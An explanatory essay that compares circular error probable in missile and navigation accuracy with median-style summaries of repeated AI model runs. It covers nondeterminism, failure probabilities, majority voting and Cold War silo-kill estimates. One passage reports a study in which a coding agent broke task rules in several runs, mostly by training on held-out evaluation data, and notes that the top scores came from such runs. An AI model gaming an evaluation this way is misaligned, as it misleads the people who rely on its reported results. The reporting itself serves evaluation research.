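# Median-style summaries of stochastic AI behaviour: what they hide, and the comparison with circular error probable

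## What is circular error probable, and what is its counterpart for an AI model?

Circular error probable (CEP) measures a weapon's accuracy as the radius of a circle that contains half of its impact points. If a bomb has a CEP of 100 metres, about half of the bombs dropped on one aim point fall inside a circle of that radius. The term comes from ballistics, and engineers also apply it to the position fixes of navigation systems. Language models, which write text in reply to a prompt, also produce varying results. If one is asked the same thing a hundred times, its answers will differ, with most of them perhaps good and a few bad. Testers usually summarise this variation with one number, and some of those numbers, like CEP, mark the halfway point of the results.

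### Ten shots around a target

*An Examination of Circular Error Probable Approximation Techniques* (Elder, 1986), a master's thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, lists ten impacts of a hypothetical missile warhead. A reader can plot them on graph paper, with the target in the middle and the line of flight running up the page. All figures are in feet.

| Shot | Range error (+ long, − short) | Azimuth error (+ right, − left) | Distance from target | Distance from average impact point |
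|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +569 | +400 | 696 | 517 |
| 2 | +429 | +324 | 538 | 358 |
| 3 | +125 | −116 | 171 | 237 |
| 4 | −214 | +50 | 220 | 355 |
| 5 | −126 | −68 | 143 | 321 |
| 6 | +302 | +257 | 397 | 216 |
| 7 | −156 | +76 | 174 | 294 |
| 8 | +158 | +96 | 185 | 34 |
| 9 | +53 | +30 | 61 | 122 |
| 10 | +204 | +155 | 256 | 78 |

Range error is how far a shot lands beyond the target or short of it, and azimuth error is how far it lands to the right or left. Averaging each column gives the average impact point, which here lies 134 feet long and 120 feet right. The distance and direction from the target to that point is the bias, about 180 feet. Bias is an error that repetition does not cancel: if the whole group sits in the wrong place, firing more shots only shows more clearly where it sits. (Ten shots are few, and some of these 180 feet may be luck.)

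Dispersion is the scatter of the shots around their own average. Variance measures it along one axis, as the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, converts the figure back to feet, giving 256 for range and 166 for azimuth. Covariance measures whether the two errors rise and fall together. They do in this group, where the shots that flew longest also went farthest right, so a contour that follows the scatter in every direction is a tilted ellipse, called the dispersion ellipse. Its long axis points about 30 degrees to the right of the line of flight, and the standard deviation is 291 feet along that axis and 91 feet across it.

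We can ignore direction and consider only each shot's distance from the target. A quantile is the value below which a stated share of outcomes falls, and the median is the 50% quantile. Five of the ten shots landed within 185 feet and the next at 220, so the median miss is halfway between, at about 202 feet. The tail consists of the outcomes farthest from what the firer wanted, here shots 1 and 2. Either could have landed a mile farther out without changing the median.

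### Where the centre of the circle lies

The CEP of these ten shots is 202 feet if the circle is centred on the target and 265 feet if it is centred on the average impact point. Either number can be called the CEP, because definitions differ on the centre. Elder's opening definition, borrowed from an earlier report, allows either "the target or mean point of impact". Haggstrom (1979), in *Sequential tests for circular probable error*, and Taub and Thomas (1983), in *Confidence Intervals for CEP When the Errors Are Elliptical Normal*, both measure from the average impact point. Taub and Thomas treat CEP as the two-dimensional form of an older statistic, the probable error, which is the distance either side of an average that contains half of the errors along a line. The glossary entry in the US Department of Defense's *circular error probable* doesn't specify a centre.

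Gallagher (1969) was already complaining that the term was ambiguous and that "one reading a report often really does not know what is meant". The complaint appears in *Some Remarks on Circular Probable Error and Other Statistics of Two-Dimensional Distributions*, a note for analysts at the US Seventh Air Force. Gallagher's own office centred CEP on the average impact point and used a separate name, median radial error, for the figure centred on the target. In the note's plot of 20 shots, the CEP around the average impact point is 102, but that point lies about 320 from the target. Anyone who took 102 for the typical miss would underestimate it by a factor of about three.

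In Elder's data, by contrast, the target-centred circle is the smaller of the two. Six of the ten shots fell within 220 feet of the target, and the few long ones pulled the average point of impact away from those six. If the crew corrected its aim by the full bias, so that the average landed on the target, the worst miss would shrink from 696 feet to 517 and the mean miss from 284 to 253. But the median miss, which is the target-centred CEP, would grow from 202 to 265, so a planner who looked only at that figure would think the correction was a mistake.

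### The same prompt, many answers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, which should make every answer to the same prompt identical.

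A model often gives different answers to the same request even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that a large open model gave 80 different answers when sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers differed because computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition slightly changes the total, and that order depends on how many other users' requests the server is handling. When Thinking Machines rewrote the arithmetic to keep a fixed order, all 1,000 answers were the same. Agents, which are models inside a program that lets them use tools and work through many steps, have further sources of variation in their surroundings. *On Randomness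 in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran each of six agent configurations ten times on a set of programming tasks and found measurable variation even at temperature 0.

A repeated sample is one more answer drawn under the same conditions. The tester decides what counts as the same conditions and has to state it. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on an Arabic-centred model, states that its developers ran each benchmark three times with identical prompts, settings and judges, and changed only the seed that starts the random draws. Nearly 90% of the results varied by less than one point between runs, but the standard deviation on the least stable benchmark was 4.2 points.

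With those conditions fixed, the prompt-level failure probability is the chance that a single sampled response to a given prompt fails. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, write it as *p* and treat each response as the toss of a weighted coin, so the chance of seeing no failure in *N* responses is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. If a prompt fails 2% of the time, a set of five responses will show no failure about 90% of the time.

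The probability depends on the judge as well as on the model. A judge is the person, program or model that labels each response a failure or not, and judges make mistakes. When one of the two researchers scored 200 responses by hand, the automated judge agreed on 80% of them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the same kind of probability for harmful answers. Its judge grades harm from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and answers graded 0.75 or above count as harmful. A stricter or looser threshold would give a different *p* for the same model.

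Angell and colleagues also separate two kinds of spread that a test score tends to mix: the spread across prompts, some of which are more dangerous than others, and the spread across answers to one prompt. Sampling another answer to the same prompt is the closest equivalent to firing again at the same target. The comparison is limited, most obviously because an answer has no range or azimuth error unless someone defines a scale for it.

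### Four summaries that look alike

Testers reduce repeated samples to a single number in several ways, and it is easy to take one for another.

The median score over runs is the direct counterpart of a target-centred CEP. In *Accelerate Bench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to speed up scientific programs and scored them by the share of running time saved, with zero for a program that gave wrong results. In the first version of the benchmark, eight agents attempted each of 32 tasks three times, and the published score used the middle run on each task. The paper also gives the averages. The agent built on the model GLM-5.2 had an average score of 17.8 and a median-based score of 19.9. The one built on Hy3 averaged 11.8, but its median-based score was 9.8, lower than its score in any of the three rounds. Such shifts happen because the median hides a success if only one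 of three attempts at a task saves time, and hides a failure if two do. Using medians instead of averages also reversed the order of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, although the gap between them is small enough to be noise.

The mean success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines it as each task's share of successful runs, averaged over all tasks. A mean includes every run, so the worst cases affect it, but it doesn't show how individual results are distributed. Gallagher's note gives the example of five misses of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 500. The median, 3, doesn't reflect the size of the largest miss. The mean is 102, although no shot missed by close to that distance.

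A mean of passes and fails also hides how the failures are distributed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random just as often. An agent that always solves the same half of its tasks and one that solves every task half the time both have a mean success rate of 50%. Over ten runs, the first succeeds every time on half of its tasks, while the second would be expected to do so on only about one task in a thousand. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) similarly criticises averages that discard the variation between runs. The mean also hides severity, since a formatting slip and a deleted file each count as one failure.

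The majority answer, or mode, is the reply that appears most often among the samples, and systems that vote over their own answers return it. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that with enough samples the vote settles on the model's most common answer, so on any one question it ends up either always right or always wrong. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time. If its wrong answers are all different, the correct one wins the vote. If 45% of its samples agree on one mistake, that mistake wins, and drawing more samples makes this more certain. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) calls this "backfire" and measures it as the accuracy lost between one sample and a vote over 64. The majority answer matches a median only when there are two possible outcomes, such as pass and fail.

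The last of the four is the difficulty at which success is 50%. The tester arranges tasks from easy to hard, fits a curve to the agent's successes and finds where the curve crosses 50%. In the best-known version, the 50% time horizon, a task's difficulty is the time a person needs to complete it. The result is a level of difficulty, in minutes or hours, and does not directly measure how often the agent succeeds on a given collection of tasks.

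Of these, the median score and the 50% difficulty are median-style summaries. The median score divides the outcomes in half, and the 50% difficulty is the level at which success is as likely as failure. A mean success rate is not median-style, even when it equals 50%, and neither is a majority answer.

### When does the same number conceal a difference that matters?

Two systems can have the same 50% number and still differ in bias, in the shape of their scatter or in their tails. Often these differences don't matter to someone choosing between the systems, but sometimes they should decide the choice.

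In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each pairing of agent and model 52 times under fixed settings. The score was the chance that the finished predictor ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Two agents, Hermes and OpenCode, used the same model and had median scores of 0.7404 and 0.7402, counting only runs that followed the task's rules on data. Hermes broke those rules in five of its 52 runs, four times by training on data reserved for evaluation, and OpenCode broke them in one. That difference could still be chance. A team that inspects the code before using it can discard such runs and treat the two agents as equals. But a team that keeps the best-scoring result without inspecting the code has reason to care about the difference, because the seven highest scores among the 312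 runs across all six pairings came from runs that broke the rules.

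## What does a single radius leave out?

If a weapon's misses follow a known pattern, analysts can calculate what the median hides. They usually assume that the range and azimuth errors each follow a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve that tends to appear when many small independent errors add up. If the average shot also lands on the target, and the scatter is the same in every direction, the pattern is circular normal. The CEP then determines every other feature of the pattern, including how often a shot goes badly wide. Real patterns depart from this ideal in several ways, so weapons with the same CEP can have very different misses.

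### The circular normal case

Write σ for the standard deviation along either axis and *r* for the distance from the target. The density of impacts falls off with distance in proportion to e<sup>−r²/2σ²</sup>. To find the share of shots that miss by more than *r*, divide the ground into thin rings around the target, multiply the density in each ring by the ring's area, and add up the rings from *r* outwards. The total is

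P(miss > *r*) = e<sup>−r²/2σ²</sup>

Half of the shots land outside the CEP, so the CEP is the value of *r* that makes this probability ½. Taking logarithms gives CEP² = 2σ² ln 2, and therefore

CEP = σ√(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.177σ

Webb (2012), in *Circular Probable Error for Circular and Noncircular Gaussian Impacts*, reaches the same result using the Rayleigh distribution, which describes the spread of distances in this pattern. The circle can be centred on either the target or the average impact point, because the two coincide here.

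Now replace *r* with *k* times the CEP. The exponent becomes −*k*² ln 2, and the formula simplifies to

P(miss > *k* × CEP) = 2<sup>−k²</sup>

One shot in 16 misses by more than twice the CEP, one in 512 by more than three times, and one in 65,536 by more than four times. The radius that holds 95% of the shots is 2.08 times the CEP, or 2.45σ.

Manufacturers of satellite navigation receivers rely on such conversions, since one may quote a CEP and another a 95% radius. Van Diggelen, in *GNSS Accuracy*, compares a receiver with an error of 5.1 metres at 95% to one with a CEP of 4 metres. The first is more accurate, because its figure converts to a CEP of about 2.4 metres. Van Diggelen also tested the conversions on about ten thousand position fixes from a GPS receiver. The errors were not quite circular, at 2.1 metres north–south and 1.2 metres east–west, but predictions made from their overall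 size came within 3% of the measured values. The measured CEP was 2.11 metres and the 95% radius was 4.15 metres. Multiplying that CEP by 2.08 gives 4.39 metres, which is about 6% too large but still good enough for choosing a receiver.

Converting a CEP to a 95% radius adds no information about the far misses, however. The conversion uses the middle of the data to set the size of the pattern and relies on an assumed shape for the rest. If that shape is wrong, the 95% radius will be wrong too, even if the CEP is very precise.

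### Unequal scatter, correlation and bias

When shots scatter more in range than in azimuth, their density varies around a ring, and the integral that adds it up gives no simple formula for the radius. A computer generally has to find the radius by trying a value, calculating the share of shots inside it and adjusting the value until that share reaches 50%.

In the extreme case, all the scatter lies along one line through the target, so only one normal error remains. Half of the shots then fall within 0.674σ of the target and 95% within 1.96σ, which makes the 95% radius 2.91 times the CEP, compared with 2.08 times for circular errors. The National Academies' *The Global Positioning System* (1995) gives a rule of thumb that equates "2 drms", twice the root mean square miss, with 2.4 times the CEP, on the stated assumption that the errors are circular. For errors on a line, that multiplier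 rises to almost 3.

Between the circle and the line, analysts use approximations. A well-known one by the statistician Frank Grubbs needs only the two variances. With S for their sum and Q for the sum of their squares, it reads

CEP ≈ √[S(1 − 2Q/9S²)³]

Webb tested the formula at many ratios between the two standard deviations, from 1 to 100, with 100 million simulated impacts for each. The circle was always slightly too large, but it held at most about 51.1% of the shots instead of 50%. *Error Statistics for Normal Random Variables* (Childs, Coffey and Travis, 1975) gives a simpler rule, in which the radius is 0.558 times the larger standard deviation plus 0.622 times the smaller. It is accurate to a few percent when the smaller is at least 0.3 times the larger. Both formulas assume that the average impact point is on the target and that the two errors are uncorrelated.

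Correlation means that the dispersion ellipse is tilted, and an analyst can remove it by turning the axes until they line up with the ellipse. These are the principal axes. If *c* is the covariance, the variances along them are

½[σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>² ± √((σ<sub>x</sub>² − σ<sub>y</sub>²)² + 4*c*²)]

Rotating the axes doesn't move the impact points, so the miss distances stay the same, and Childs and colleagues prove that the CEP does too. But the errors become uncorrelated along the new axes, so the approximations apply.

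When two errors have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of 0.9, the variances along the principal axes are 1.9σ² and 0.1σ², so the shots form an ellipse more than four times as long as it is wide. Its CEP is about 0.99σ and its 95% radius is about 2.72σ. Someone who looked only at the two standard deviations would assume a circular pattern and report 1.18σ and 2.45σ instead. The total variance is 2σ² in either case, but the correlation puts nearly all of it along one axis. Many shots land closer to the target because the error across the ellipse is small, while the worst shots land farther out along its length, so the CEP shrinks even though the 95% radius grows.

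Elder reports a comparison by C. C. Smith, an engineer at the contractor TRW, in which skipping the rotation made the CEP wrong by as much as 23% in one case. An error of that size can arise when two equally variable errors are perfectly correlated. All the shots then lie on a diagonal line, and the formulas above show that the circular formula overstates the CEP by 23%.

The last complication is bias, which moves the centre of the pattern away from the target. A small bias has little effect on a target-centred CEP. In Elder's tables, a circular pattern with a standard deviation of 1,000 has a CEP of 1,177 when it is centred on the target. A bias of 424 raises this by less than 5%, to 1,231, and a bias of 990 raises it to 1,470. Bias and scatter combine roughly like the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, so the smaller adds little to the total.

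Elder compared faster methods with a numerical benchmark at 440 combinations of bias and ellipse shape. Three algebraic approximations, two of them by Grubbs, were about 99% accurate for most combinations. Accuracy fell to between 95% and 99% for narrow ellipses, those with a short axis less than 0.3 times the long one. The approximations were used because they were faster. They took about two seconds on Elder's personal computer, while the benchmark took between two minutes and two hours and failed to converge for some narrow ellipses with a large bias.

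Elder also reports a drop to between 90% and 98% wherever the average error along an axis equals the standard deviation along it. This drop is probably a fault in the benchmark. For a circular pattern with a standard deviation of 1,000, the CEP should rise steadily as the average error on both axes goes from 900 to 1,000 to 1,100. The benchmark gives 1,654, 1,652 and 1,870. At the middle point, the other four methods all give values between 1,741 and 1,758, where a smooth curve would pass.

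Elder's treatment of the ten shots listed in the previous section contains a different error. The thesis gives their CEP as 316 feet by the benchmark and 324 to 344 feet by the approximations, and contrasts these with the plain median of 202 feet to show how inaccurate a median is in a small sample. But the rotated averages in that calculation put the average impact point 284 feet from the target. The actual distance is 180 feet, and rotation cannot change it. With the correct distance, numerical integration gives a CEP of about 258 feet. This halves the gap between the normal model and the median, and ten shots are too few to settle which is closer to the truth. Even in the ideal circular case, a sample of ten leaves considerable uncertainty. In Taub and Thomas's example of such a sample, the estimated CEP is 116 feet, and the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible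 with the data, runs from 88 to 167 feet.

### The formula with a covariance too many

A widely copied passage, found for example on the volunteer-written encyclopedia Military Wiki, gives a shortcut for patterns with bias or correlation. The method is to add the variance in range, the variance in azimuth, the covariance between them and the square of the bias, then take the square root, which is supposedly the "radius of a circle within which 50% of rounds will land". Both the sum and the use of its square root as the 50% radius are wrong.

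The covariance doesn't belong in the sum. By Pythagoras, the squared miss distance is the squared range error plus the squared azimuth error, and nothing in it multiplies one error by the other. The average of each square is that error's variance plus the square of its mean, so

mean squared miss = σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>² + bias²

For patterns without bias, Childs and colleagues likewise give the squared root mean square error as the sum of the variances, whatever the covariance. The variance of a sum such as *x* + *y* includes a covariance term, but a miss distance is not such a sum.

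The mistake is clear when the correlation changes sign. With equal variances, the copied formula gives a radius of 1.70σ for a correlation of +0.9 and 1.05σ for −0.9. But the second pattern is a mirror image of the first, so its miss distances are the same. The correct root mean square is 1.41σ for both, and would be the same with no correlation. Covariance affects the CEP only through the shape of the ellipse, and in this example it lowers the CEP whether it is positive or negative.

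Without the covariance term, the square root is the root mean square miss, which is still not a 50% radius. In a circular normal pattern, 63.2% of the shots fall within it, as the conversion table in the European Space Agency's *Accuracy* (2011) also shows. For errors along a line, the share is 68%. Military Wiki's table lists the root mean square at "63 to 68" percent, which contradicts the passage above it. For Elder's ten shots, the root mean square miss is 341 feet, and seven of the ten landed within that distance.

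### Two ways to hide a bias

A CEP centred on the average impact point omits the bias, which made it misleading for the 20 shots in Gallagher's plot. It can still be the right measure for someone who is about to adjust the sights. For this reason, *Circular Error Probable (CEP)*, a reference page on shooting precision, treats "sighting in" as a separate question from precision.

A target-centred CEP combines bias and scatter into one number. A weapon with a target-centred CEP of 100 metres could have no bias and a standard deviation of 85 metres in every direction, a bias of 67 metres and a standard deviation of 68, or a bias of almost 100 metres and hardly any scatter. In the first case the weapon needs better engineering, but in the last it needs only a new aim point. The same distinction matters for programs, which may repeat one mistake or make many different ones.

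Bias can also look like scatter before anyone calculates a CEP. Gallagher warned that the choice of axes could reveal or conceal a systematic error. Bombing records usually gave each impact by compass direction from the target, although the direction of attack was often more informative. If aircraft attack from all sides and every bomb lands 100 metres beyond the target along its aircraft's line of flight, the impacts form a ring around the target on a north-up map. Their average is at the target, so there seems to be no bias. When each impact is plotted relative to its own aircraft's heading, they all fall on one spot 100 metres beyond the target. Both versions of the CEP are 100 metres on the north-up map, and neither shows that aiming 100 metres short would put every bomb on the target.

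### Four patterns with a CEP of 100 metres

The table compares four patterns that all have a target-centred CEP of 100 metres. Each pattern is normally distributed, except for the wild shots in the last row.

| Pattern | How the shots fall | 95% radius | Within 50 m | Beyond 300 m | Beyond 400 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | σ = 84.9 m in every direction, average on target | 208 m | 15.9% | 0.20% | 0.0015% |
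| Line | σ = 148.3 m along one line, none across it, average on target | 291 m | 26.4% | 4.3% | 0.70% |
| Offset cluster | σ = 10 m in every direction, average 99.5 m from target | 116 m | under 0.0001% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Circular with wild shots | 98% with σ = 83.7 m around the target, 2% kilometres away | 221 m | 16.0% | 2.2% | 2.0% |

If a weapon must land within 50 metres to work, the line is the best of the four patterns. About one in four of its shots lands that close, compared with fewer than one in a million for the offset cluster. The order is different for someone 400 metres from the target. The cluster poses practically no danger to them, and shots land beyond that distance over 450 times as often in the line pattern as in the circular one.

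Even these probabilities leave out direction. All of the line's long misses fall at its two ends, so a building 400 metres from the target along the line is at risk, while one 400 metres to the side is not. In the offset cluster, every shot lands near one spot, so a house there is in far more danger than the target. No radius can show this, whatever percentage of shots it contains, so a reader also needs the average impact point and the dispersion ellipse.

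The cluster is also the easiest to correct. Moving the aim point by 99.5 metres would cut its target-centred CEP from 100 metres to about 12. Moving the aim point would not help the circular and line patterns, because their averages are already on the target.

Some analysts estimate the CEP by multiplying the root mean square miss by 0.83, which is correct for a centred circular pattern. *Circular Error Probable (CEP)* warns that the method becomes "seriously wrong" when the bias is large. For the cluster, the root mean square miss is about 100 metres, so the method gives a CEP of 84 metres. A circle of that radius around the target would hold about 5% of the shots instead of half.

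### Why a few wild shots barely move the median

In the table's last row, 2% of the shots land kilometres away, perhaps because a guidance unit failed, and the CEP is still 100 metres. Without those shots it would be 98.5 metres. If a share *w* of the shots miss this badly, the circle that contains half of all shots must contain 0.5/(1 − *w*) of the rest. For *w* = 2% that is 51% instead of 50%, so the circle only has to be slightly larger. Even if 10% of the shots missed this badly, the radius would grow by only about 8%.

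Unlike the median, an average depends on how far out the wild shots land. If they all land 5 kilometres from the target, the mean miss is about 203 metres and the root mean square miss is about 717 metres. At 10 kilometres, these rise to about 303 and 1,419 metres. Neither average describes a typical shot, but a large gap between an average and the median is a sign that some shots landed far from the target.

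The 95% radius barely reflects the wild shots here. It is 221 metres, only 13 metres larger than in the circular pattern, because it leaves out 5% of the shots and fewer than 5% are wild. A 99% radius would be measured in kilometres. In general, a radius that contains a given share of the shots does not measure how far away a group lies if that group is smaller than the share left outside.

Insensitivity to wild shots is an advantage when estimating the CEP itself. *Performance Comparison of Circular and Spherical Error Probable Estimators*, a 2021 report from Sandia National Laboratories, compares the sample median with two methods that calculate the CEP from a model of the scatter. When the impacts were normally distributed and centred on the target, the model-based methods were less uncertain by about 2% of the true CEP. When outliers corrupted the data, or the distribution was unknown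 and not normal, the median "dramatically outperforms" them, especially in avoiding systematic error. This weakens Elder's case against the median in small samples, which assumed normally distributed impacts. It doesn't make the median a better guide to the tail, because the report measures how well each method estimates the 50% radius.

The CEP can be used to estimate far misses only if they have the same causes as the near ones, and the CEP itself provides no evidence about that. Van Diggelen points out that in a set of 100 position fixes, the 98% radius depends only on the worst three, which may be unrepresentative, so it can be more reliable to measure the CEP and convert it. This is good advice for a receiver whose errors come from many small sources. For the pattern with wild shots, however, the conversion would give a 99% radius of 258 metres, when the true figure is several kilometres.

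A short test series may not include any wild shots. Elder notes that missile testers usually had no more than 15 flights. If 2% of shots go wild, there is about a 74% chance that 15 flights will include none.

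## What happened when planners relied on CEP?

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, American strategists used CEP to help judge whether Soviet missiles could destroy American land-based missiles before they were launched. Tens of billions of dollars depended on the answer. Most of the American land-based missiles were Minutemen. There were 1,000 of them, each in an underground concrete silo that only a very close nuclear explosion would break. The Soviet Union had begun to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a separate target, so part of its force could in theory attack every silo twice. The success of such an attack depended mainly on accuracy.

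In October 1977 the Soviet Union began testing missiles with better guidance. US intelligence put their CEP at 220 to 280 metres (Podvig, 2008, *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*). In 1981 it estimated that an attack with two warheads per silo could destroy 75 to 80% of the Minuteman force. Those who feared such an attack called the danger the "window of vulnerability", and it became the main argument for a new generation of American missiles. In *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, Bunn and Tsipis (1983) accepted the estimated CEP and asked what else could go wrong for the attacker.

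### From a CEP to a kill probability

Bunn and Tsipis assumed a CEP of 250 metres for the SS-19, one of the new Soviet missiles, and a yield of about half a megaton for each of its warheads. The pressure from an explosion of that size can break a Minuteman silo up to about 300 metres away, a distance called the lethal radius. The calculation counts a silo as destroyed if the warhead lands within this radius and as intact otherwise.

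In a circular normal pattern centred on the target, the chance of missing by more than *k* times the CEP is 2<sup>−k²</sup>. Here *k* is 300/250, or 1.2, so

P(kill) = 1 − 2<sup>−1.44</sup> ≈ 0.63

If two warheads attack the same silo and their errors are independent, the chance of destroying it is 86%, because both miss with a probability of 0.37². But some missiles fail in flight, and Bunn and Tsipis thought 75% reliability more plausible than 100%. That lowers the chance of destroying the silo to 47% with one warhead and 72% with two. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff were then quoting 70 to 75%.

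The CEP describes only the warheads that arrive. If failures count as misses, the circle that holds half of all the warheads has a radius of 315 metres instead of 250, which puts its edge just outside the lethal radius.

The calculation also assumes that the average impact point is on the silo. Bunn and Tsipis define CEP around the average impact point, so a bias does not change the CEP. The table uses their CEP and lethal radius but moves the average impact point away from the silo.

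| Bias | CEP around average impact point | CEP around silo | Kill probability, one warhead that arrives | Kill probability, two warheads at 75% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 250 m | 250 m | 63% | 72% |
| 100 m | 250 m | 264 m | 59% | 69% |
| 200 m | 250 m | 306 m | 49% | 60% |
| 300 m | 250 m | 373 m | 35% | 45% |

If the bias equals the lethal radius, a single warhead's chance of destroying the silo falls from 63% to about 35%, but a planner who looked only at the CEP around the average impact point would see no change. The CEP around the silo, 373 metres, would have been a better guide, because putting it into the simple formula gives 36%, close to the actual chance.

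People in this dispute used both definitions of CEP. In November 1980, the journalists Andrew and Alexander Cockburn attacked official claims about missile accuracy in The New York Review of Books and described CEP as a radius around the intended point of impact. Gallagher had complained about the ambiguity eleven years earlier.

If the bias is larger than the lethal radius, better precision can make the weapon less effective. With a bias of 400 metres, a warhead with a CEP of 250 metres destroys the silo 21% of the time. Halving the CEP to 125 metres lowers this to 14%, because fewer warheads stray far enough from the average impact point to destroy the silo.

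### Two thousand warheads and a single trial

An attacker sending 2,000 warheads might expect good and bad luck to cancel out. Bunn and Tsipis agreed that this holds for errors that vary independently from one warhead to the next. The overall result of 2,000 independent trials will almost certainly be close to the average, as with 2,000 rolls of a die.

Other errors affect many warheads at once. If the attacker's map places one silo 20 metres too far south, it probably misplaces the neighbouring silos in the same way. Missiles launched from neighbouring sites pass through almost the same gravity field, so an error in the attacker's model of that field will make them all miss in a similar direction. Warheads falling on one missile field also meet the same winds. The attack is only one trial of each shared error, however many warheads it affects. Bunn and Tsipis compared this to a single roll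 of two dice, which might well come up 2 or 12 instead of 7.

Suppose the attacker thinks there is an even chance of no bias or of a bias of 0.15 nautical miles, about 280 metres. By Bunn and Tsipis's figures, an attack with two warheads per silo at 75% reliability would destroy 72% of the silos without the bias and 50% with it. If all the warheads share the bias, the attacker will destroy either about 720 of the 1,000 silos or about 500, with equal probability. If each warhead instead had an even chance of being biased, independently of the others, the attacker would destroy about 620 silos and could be 95% sure of the total to within about 30.

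The average result is nearly the same whether the warheads' errors are independent or shared, but the attacker can predict the outcome only if they are independent. Attacking more silos would not average out a shared error, just as running more copies of one AI model does not average out a flaw they all have. A second warhead aimed at the same silo is also a less reliable backup than it seems, since whatever made the first one miss may affect the second.

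### What the missile tests could show

Bunn and Tsipis accepted two limits to this argument. A bias below about 100 metres would have had almost no effect on an attack against these silos, because a warhead could miss by three times that distance and still succeed. They also thought that peacetime testing could remove the most important biases in the guidance system itself. If test shots repeatedly land to one side of the target, engineers can adjust the instruments until the shots are centred on it.

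The Pentagon relied on such corrections in its reply to the Cockburns. Colonel Alan MacLaren of the US Air Force told them that gravity and the atmosphere were "unimportant if we have done our homework right".

But test shots can only reveal the bias on the route they fly. In tests, American missiles flew from California to Kwajalein, an atoll in the Pacific, and Soviet ones flew from European Russia to the Kamchatka peninsula in the Russian far east. In a war, both sides would have fired north over the Arctic. A missile's instruments cannot measure gravity directly, so its computer needs a model of the gravity field along the route. Tests over one route cannot check the model for another.

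The tests were easier than a real attack in other ways. Most Soviet tests covered about 6,500 kilometres, while many wartime flights would have covered nearly 10,000. Engineers could adjust for the extra distance only by calculation. The air over Kwajalein is among the calmest in the world, whereas heavy rain or snow over a real target would wear away a warhead's nose cone faster and make its path less predictable. There were also few tests. A new American missile typically had 25 to 30, followed by five to ten a year.

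Richard Garwin, a physicist and former presidential science adviser, told the Cockburns that the bias changed with every new missile model and every new range, and that nobody had ever calculated it beforehand. James Schlesinger, then Secretary of Defense, had similarly told a Senate subcommittee in 1974 that neither side could become accurate enough for a confident first strike, because neither could know how accurate its missiles would be outside the test range.

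None of this shows how large the bias would have been. Bunn and Tsipis estimated that errors in the gravity model, the fuse and the target's position might each contribute several tens of metres. A total bias well above 100 metres would therefore have required several of these errors to act in the same direction, or an unusually large effect from the weather. The Cockburns cite a calculation in which a jet stream of 180 knots pushes a warhead about 325 metres off course, but that is the wind's whole effect, and an attacker with a good forecast could have corrected for some of it.

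The most direct evidence comes from *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* (Leitenberg, 1985), which describes an analysis of American tests in the early 1970s. In some of those tests, the bias was larger than the CEP. This makes a large bias on an untried route believable, but it doesn't show that later missiles would have had one. Nobody could measure the bias over the Arctic without firing missiles along that route, so this part of the dispute remained open.

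### The estimate of the CEP was itself wrong

Bunn and Tsipis also examined uncertainties other than bias. They started from the 72% result for two warheads per silo and made one assumption at a time less favourable to the attacker.

| Change | Share of silos destroyed |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| CEP 10% larger | 66% |
| Reliability 10% lower | 67% |
| Explosive yield 25% lower | 66% |
| Silos 20% harder | 68% |
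| Explosions of the first wave disrupt the second | 65% |

When all of these went against the attacker at once, the share fell to 45%, even without any significant bias. Adding a bias of 280 metres lowered it to 31%. Most of the fall therefore came from causes other than bias, so better reporting of the bias would have solved only part of the problem.

Bunn and Tsipis admitted that so much bad luck at once might be unlikely, but did not estimate its probability. Some of the surprises could also have favoured the attacker. They concluded that an attack would probably destroy between 50 and 90% of the American land-based missiles. They called it "grotesquely misleading" to quote a two-digit percentage without mentioning the uncertainty.

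Using Soviet documents that came to light later, Podvig found that Soviet planners put the CEP of the improved missiles at 350 to 400 metres, not the estimated 220 to 280. With a CEP of 400 metres and everything else as Bunn and Tsipis assumed, one warhead that arrives has a 32% chance of destroying a silo, and two warheads at 75% reliability have a 43% chance. Correcting the CEP alone lowers the result slightly more than all of Bunn and Tsipis's unfavourable changes combined. US intelligence had moved towards the higher figure in 1985, when it revised its estimate of the SS-19's accuracy. Leitenberg reports that this revision cut the estimated kill probability of one warhead from 51% to 32%, and of two from 76% to 54%.

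Podvig's CEP figures depend on the assumption that the misses formed a circular normal pattern. Soviet documents gave accuracy as a "maximum error" of 2.7 standard deviations, which Podvig divided by 2.3 to get the CEP. If all the scatter lay along one line, the right divisor would be 4, and a maximum error of 920 metres would mean a CEP of 230 metres instead of 400. The Soviet missiles would then have been about as accurate as the Americans feared. The real pattern was probably less extreme, since Podvig also plots the individual misses from one missile's flight tests and gives their CEP as about 400 metres.

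### Conversion factors in satellite navigation

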